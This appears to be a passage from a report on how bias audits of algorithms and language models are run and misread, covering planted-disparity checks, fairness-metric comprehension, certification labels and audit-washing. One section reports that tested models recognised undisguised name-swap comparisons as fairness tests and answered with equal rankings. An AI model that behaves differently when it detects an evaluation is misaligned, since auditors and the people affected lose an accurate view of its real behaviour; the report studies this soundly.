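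Someone must also decide how much local variation is legitimate. In simulations that gave the auditor perfect information about each area, allowing finer local variation cut the detection rate from 46.6% to 14.6%. A regulator that made this decision after seeing the outcomes could get almost any verdict it wanted, so the researchers want it made beforehand. Their percentages apply to their own metric, not to the four-fifths rule, but the same reasoning applies to the rule because an impact ratio also depends on where people live and what else differs between those places.

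### Language models in hiring, lending and triage

Auditors of language models have even more choices, because they usually write the test material themselves. A common method is to submit the same application under different names and compare the answers. Some studies have found that models favour women and minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise these groups.

In Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on appeals for charitable aid, the same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field they used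 12 applicant profiles under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates with ties allowed.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage in the charity benchmark. In yes-or-no decisions, models shortlisted applications with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

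The order of the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This is a standardised effect of 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data are too imprecise to establish which is really larger. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could therefore mistake an effect of position for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each group in every position equally often.

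The auditors report a mistake in their own test. When, as a check, they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower because the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was close to zero.

Models also noticed when they were being tested. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked in a separate session to describe the purpose of such a request in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, which disguised the test, they did so only 2% of the time. (A multiple-choice version of the question gave much higher figures, but models also picked "fairness test" for 74% of requests that contained no demographic comparison.)

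When the models recognised a test and ranked applications equally, the ties were not evidence for or against a concealed bias. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and identical qualifications deserve equal ranks anyway. The ranking results therefore depend on the disguised tests.

### Planted disparities

If an audit finds no bias, the system may be unbiased or the audit may be unable to detect bias. Auditors can test the second possibility by planting a disparity of known size in the data and checking whether their analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four such disparities in the triage rankings.

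| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but only the estimates for the two larger disparities are clearly distinguishable from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 places, so a real penalty of that size could have gone unnoticed in triage.

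For hiring, the researchers collected more rankings until they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places for Black names. They decided to do this after seeing the first results, but they disclosed the decision and kept the new data separate from the 36 planned comparisons. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the evidence against a large penalty is strongest for hiring.

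### Why the null result is not a certificate

Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as a fairness certificate. They signalled race and gender only through names, used short instructions, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. An employer's software may differ in all three respects.

A model can infer a person's ethnicity or gender from details other than their name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), researchers in Singapore removed names from CVs but left details such as languages and hobbies. Across 18 models, CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those with details associated with Malay and Indian women. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models infer a user's race much more readily from some cues than from others, so an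 auditor's choice of cue can change the conclusion. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic detail to hiring requests also changed the result, producing gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates.

In medical audits, a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated, identical requests. If an auditor changes a patient's sex and 10% of that system's answers change, most of those changes could be noise. An audit should therefore also measure how often answers change when the same request is repeated.

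Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but in an earlier round of four models they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings made a much larger difference. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital would need to test the exact configuration it plans to use and check whether its treatment advice is good.

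### A model that looked unbiased because it could not judge

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked the free versions of eight AI platforms to rate fictitious CVs out of 100, changing only the names. The version of Grok he tested looked almost perfectly neutral. For a finance job and a human resources job, its average score was the same for every combination of race and sex.

Webster then removed the names and submitted CVs for the wrong jobs. The table gives the ratings for a post as human resources manager.

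| Candidate's experience | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call centres and banking | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok treated every group alike partly because it rated nearly everyone highly. In another test, Webster wrote a CV for a service worker with no finance experience and submitted it for a finance director job. Grok gave it 15. When he added finance terms in nonsensical ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital, the score rose to 92. ChatGPT gave both versions low scores.

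The score of 15 shows that Grok could reject some unsuitable candidates, but it seems to have rewarded business vocabulary without checking whether the experience fitted the job. An audit that only compared ratings by race and sex would have missed this. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Webster recommends that every bias audit also test competence, using mismatched and keyword-stuffed CVs like his. An employer could run these tests with only a handful of CVs. Passing them would show only that the tool can recognise an obviously unsuitable candidate, not that it can predict job performance.

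## How a passed audit comes to be read as a certificate

Few bias audits end in a formal certification, but readers often treat a pass as one. People who hear that a tool passed rarely learn which tests the auditor ran. Dunham describes employers who ask a vendor about an audit, hear that the tool passed, and move on. Police forces have presented the lack of a significant difference as proof of no disparity, and many news outlets reported that the Apple Card investigation had cleared Goldman Sachs of bias.

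### What people understand by a fairness metric

Many people misunderstand fairness metrics even after a plain-language explanation. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, using two online surveys with samples meant to resemble the US population. In the first, 147 people read about a decision-maker, such as a hiring manager, who had to follow a fairness rule requiring equal selection rates for men and women. Participants then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants may be mostly men or mostly women.) On average, they got 6.2 of the nine right.

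In the second survey, each of 349 people read one of four hiring rules: equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equalized odds. The average score was 53%. Seven of the nine questions had only two possible answers, so a person who guessed would have got nearly half right. The score is a rough measure, because the researchers dropped questions that did not fit well with the rest and kept only four for the false negative rule.

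The rule requiring equal false negative rates was the hardest to understand, and participants scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on the rule requiring equal selection rates. It is equivalent to equal opportunity, because groups with equal false negative rates also have equal true positive rates. Several participants could not see why a manager would reject any qualified applicants. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

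In the second survey, the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but people who felt more confident did not score higher on comprehension. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. Someone who reads that a tool is "fair" may likewise substitute their own idea of fairness for the one the auditor tested.

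Saha and colleagues also worry that people who understand a metric least will object to it least. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule scored 7.0 out of 9, while those who agreed with it scored 5.5. The correlation in the second survey was very weak (−0.11), so the worry is reasonable but the evidence for it is limited.

The fairness claim that people like best may be one of the least informative. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) reports an online experiment in which prospective job applicants, shown three fairness criteria, responded best to "fairness through unawareness", where the algorithm does not use traits such as gender. According to Northeastern Global News, the other criteria, including equal selection rates and equal opportunity, were either unpopular or made no difference. The positive response came mostly from women and non-binary people. Yet the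 hospital software that predicted cost did not use race, Amsterdam's welfare model did not use nationality, and both produced large gaps between groups.

### What a label adds to trust

A label saves readers from having to understand the metric. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a label on 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, then rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then saw a certification label and rated the same two systems again, this time as systems that had earned it.

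| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 72 | 76 |

The label had its largest effect where a mistake would do the most harm, and 71% of participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label. But the same people gave both sets of ratings and could easily guess the purpose of the study, which may have inflated the increase. A comparison with a second group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label would have shown by how much.

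The researchers used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. It has 35 criteria, of which 12 concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability and six "fair user interaction". The last category requires, for example, that the provider treat all users equally and not vary prices based on their data. Of the 12 people the researchers interviewed about these categories, 11 said the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said so about fair user interaction.

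A lender with this label could therefore gain trust in its loan decisions partly because it encrypts customers' data. The label also omitted accuracy figures. Some interviewees wanted to know how often the AI was right, and warned that a label without this information could lead to "blind trust".

Certification labels may also harm companies that don't have them. Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found in three studies that a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a larger effect. After seeing labelled systems, people trusted unlabelled ones less. A careful company that publishes its error rates but has no label could lose customers to a less careful one that has bought an audit.

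Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* found that, in job advertisements that mentioned hiring bias, a policy of sharing information about AI with candidates raised trust in the company more than a third-party audit did. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed views on whether companies should certify themselves or pay someone else to do it. The interviews also showed a conflict between keeping a label simple and including enough detail. Bias audits face the same conflict, because a simple label leaves out details that determine what the result means, such as the threshold and the population.

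### How developers decide that a model has passed

Developers, who often produce the first fairness results, can also misread them. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. The task was to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring.

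Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such characteristics, without considering whether other facts about a pupil might act as proxies. Seven participants had also planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after discovering that the toolkits supported this better, which changed the question they were asking about the pupils. Only two participants in the study objected to adapting a problem to a toolkit.

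Most participants copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. They may have been hurrying to finish the interview, but 14 of 24 people who answered a related question in the researchers' online survey said they would look for the fastest fix at work too. Of 31 who answered another question, only five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. One respondent wanted toolkits to produce scorecards to show to customers and investors. Those customers and investors could then take a developer's quick check as evidence of fairness.

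Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners about a model to predict hospital readmissions. Twelve applied every available toolkit metric without considering what it meant, and accepted the model once certain metrics reached values they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten participants with no practical experience of fairness work did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced. One participant said that many companies treat fairness as "just a small checkbox."

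The toolkits also did some good. The ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness in their first task, but after a tutorial on a toolkit they compared metrics and discussed trade-offs with accuracy. Talking to others seemed to make people more critical. All ten participants who had worked more closely with researchers or colleagues from other fields chose metrics to suit the model's use, while half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at all the metrics without asking what they meant. These are small groups of volunteers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *Harmful Impacts of ML*, which also draws on 30 interviews with developers, found no common standard in their concerns or practices.

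None of these studies measured how bankers, clinicians or judges change their decisions after seeing a bias audit, and there seems to be no published study that does. The label experiments asked members of the public about imaginary systems. A bank's compliance officer may be more sceptical than they were, or may be less sceptical because of a deadline and a strong wish to hear that the model passed.

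### How much trust a pass deserves

It can be reasonable to trust a tool more after it passes an audit. How much more depends on how often biased tools pass and how often fair ones do. Suppose vendors sell 1,000 hiring tools, of which 300 are seriously biased.

| | Fair tools that pass | Biased tools that pass | Biased share of tools that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audit | 630 of 700 (90%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 9% |
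| Lenient audit | 630 of 700 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 22% |
| Lenient audit, with a private second attempt | 693 of 700 (99%) | 252 of 300 (84%) | 27% |

Before any audit, an employer who picks a tool at random has a 30% chance of getting a biased one. A pass in the strict audit reduces this to 9%, which is valuable. A pass in the lenient audit reduces it only to 22%. If vendors can also hire a second auditor when they fail and publish only the better result, the chance is 27%, and the audit has told the employer almost nothing. (The last row assumes that the two audits are independent.)

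Nobody knows these rates for real bias audits. To estimate them, researchers would have to give auditors systems with known flaws and count how many they catch, much as Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their own data. Without that evidence, no one can say whether the nine points of extra trust in the Swiss survey were too many or too few. A record of failures would also help, because readers can't tell a good tool from a bad one when all of an auditor's clients pass.

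### What a certificate needs

Proposals for more reliable bias audits usually model them on financial audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts the financial audit into a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other published framework. All six authors were affiliated with BABL AI, which sells such audits.

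The process has five steps. The auditor first learns how the system works, then collects documents from the company. Next, the auditor verifies this evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with a verdict on each criterion, an overall result and a formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certification stating whether it passed or failed.

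In the version the paper develops, the company runs the bias tests itself and the auditor checks its work. The argument for this division is that auditors who run the tests may be too close to the work to judge it impartially. The division is also cheaper for a company with many systems. The paper accepts that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An auditor who sees only what the company submits may also miss a test the company ran but left out.

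The financial comparison also shows how little a good audit may establish. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter. A company that lost money all year can receive a favourable opinion if its accounts report the loss correctly. Investors can read the accounts as well as the opinion, so they are unlikely to mistake a favourable opinion for good financial results. Someone who sees only the word "passed" on a bias audit doesn't have the detailed results to check.

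BABL AI's criteria for New York's hiring law create the same risk. They require a company to define its data and groups, publish the impact ratios and calculate statistical significance in line with federal guidelines. The company must also make someone responsible for bias risks and complete a risk assessment. These requirements are useful and go beyond the law. But the main criteria set no minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 might pass because the company measured and disclosed it properly.

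A certificate of fairness would need a fixed standard for the results, a defined scope, an independent and accredited assessor, an expiry date and a way to withdraw it. The table compares a New York bias audit with the Digital Trust Label on these points.

| Requirement | New York bias audit | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | No minimum impact ratio | 35 criteria, six of them on fair user interaction |
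| Defined scope | One tool, but the data may come from several employers | One digital product or service |
| Independent assessor | Yes, under conflict-of-interest rules | Yes, and a separate committee checks the report |
| Accredited assessor | Not required | Auditing experts sit on the committee |
| Expiry | Employers need a new audit each year | Three years, with two audits in that time |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under the audit law | The provider must fix problems before receiving the label |

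The label is closer to a certification, but it covers digital trust in general, and its few fairness criteria do not amount to a test of error rates. New York's audit measures bias more directly but sets no standard.

Scope and expiry matter because the system that people use can differ from the one the auditor tested. The fairness of models for US veterans' hospitals improved or worsened over ten years, and Essex Police's supplier has changed its facial recognition software since the published tests. A certificate should name the version, the operating threshold and the population, and it should lapse when any of them changes substantially, even before its expiry date. Someone must have the power to withdraw it, and must receive enough data after certification to know when to do so.

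Auditors who own no shares in a client may still lack independence, because the client usually pays them, as in finance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* lists possible safeguards, such as banning auditors from selling other services to the client, making them legally liable for false assurance, or letting the government choose them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that trust in financial auditing depends on professionalism, independence and trust in institutions, which developed through long interaction between auditors and the people who rely on them. A new bias-audit firm can quickly produce reports that look like a financial auditor's, but it needs longer to build that history.

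Researchers also disagree about who should write the standards. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) calls for the government to require audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under official oversight. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards written by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts. But better auditing does not settle the choice between metrics. Two accredited auditors could both do excellent work on COMPAS and reach opposite verdicts if one checked for predictive parity and the other for equal false positive rates. The body that wrote the standard would have to choose a metric and defend the choice on ethical and legal grounds.

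### Audit-washing

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu use "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for claiming credit from an inadequate audit. They argue that such an audit can hide problems and be taken as permission to keep using a bad system. A hospital that doubts its risk model may keep investigating it, but may stop if an auditor passes the model. A nurse who later reports a pattern of missed patients will then have to argue against the audit result.

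Most of their evidence comes from fields other than bias auditing. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. These assessments measure a company against its own goals instead of an external standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it during the same period in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. Bias audits closely resemble these assessments when a vendor chooses the metric and cut-off for its own product.

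Goodman and Tréhu's main case, Facebook, fits the argument less well. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. In their final report, published in July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals.

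Nobody who read this audit could have thought that Facebook had passed, so it did not give false assurance. To the extent that it failed, it failed because the company could decide which findings to act on. Upstart had the same freedom when it did not adopt the less discriminatory lending model that Relman Colfax had found. An honest auditor cannot fix this problem; it takes a regulator, court or contract that attaches consequences to the findings.

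Other researchers also worry about false assurance. Manheim and colleagues write that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, describe AI audit practice as "muddled and imprecise". *A Framework for Assurance Audits* borrows a related idea, the "regress of mistrust", from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing. If outsiders can't see how an auditor works, the question of whether to trust the company becomes whether to trust the auditor, and they may want someone to audit the auditor.

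Imperfect audits can still expose problems. The AI Now Institute says audits such as ProPublica's were pivotal in building public campaigns against harmful AI. ProPublica's study, though flawed, also prompted the research that explained why fairness metrics conflict. New York's audits have many gaps, but Gerchick and colleagues still used them to show how common low impact ratios were. The prospect of an audit may also encourage a company to look for problems beforehand. Goodman and Tréhu themselves support audits and want better ones.

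Whether a weak audit does more good than harm probably depends on what gets published. If the report includes the counts for each group, outsiders can recalculate the ratios, try another metric and challenge the verdict, which limits the damage from the auditor's mistakes. If the company publishes only a badge or the word "passed", outsiders have nothing to check, and even an honest mistake can last for years. Raji, Xu and colleagues similarly argue in *Outsider Oversight* that policy on AI audits has neglected what other fields have learned about the importance of letting third parties take part effectively.

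Incentives have a similar effect. Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that companies can gain from having a label and lose from lacking one, which gives them a reason to commission audits. But because the reward is for the label, a company has a commercial reason to choose a lenient auditor over a strict one if both award similar badges, and the strict auditor will lose clients. A common standard would reduce this pressure, as would requiring companies to publish every audit they commission, including the ones they fail.

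### What institutions attach to passing

In healthcare, an outside body may assess the hospital instead of the model. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025, covering areas including governance, staff training, monitoring and bias assessment. A hospital that follows the guidance should be better at finding a biased alert, but following it is not evidence that any particular alert is fair. A well-run hospital may discover that its sepsis model misses sepsis in more women than men, and a badly run one may have bought a good model by luck. The process can improve care if accreditors reward hospitals for finding and reporting such gaps, but it gives hospitals a reason not to look for them if accreditors treat a discovered gap as a failure.

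Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the act's requirements, before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The developers of such software assess it themselves, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products such as medical devices, which other EU safety laws already cover. These bodies issue certificates that last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and can suspend or withdraw them.

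*A Framework for Assurance Audits* cites an argument by Mökander and colleagues that conformity assessment should count as auditing. But when developers assess themselves, the result would be a company's own declaration under the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A customer who sees the CE mark on a hiring tool could easily assume that an official had tested it for bias. The EU AI Act requires developers to examine their data for possible biases and keep technical documentation, so the authorities can check their work later. But it sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups, and a developer could meet its requirements with a tool that fails the four-fifths rule.

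In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required the opposite of a certificate, a written warning in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must be told that the developer keeps its method secret and that the scores are based on data about groups of offenders. They must also be told that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that no one had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

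There seems to be no study of whether these warnings change sentences. The warnings may make a judge more cautious about COMPAS in general, but they contain no error rates, so a judge can't tell how much to adjust a particular score or in which direction. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated in Broward County, so a judge who wanted to predict rearrest would have had little reason to adjust them by race. PATTERN's general scores, by contrast, overstated Black men's risk. A judge who read the same warning about both tools would not learn of this difference.
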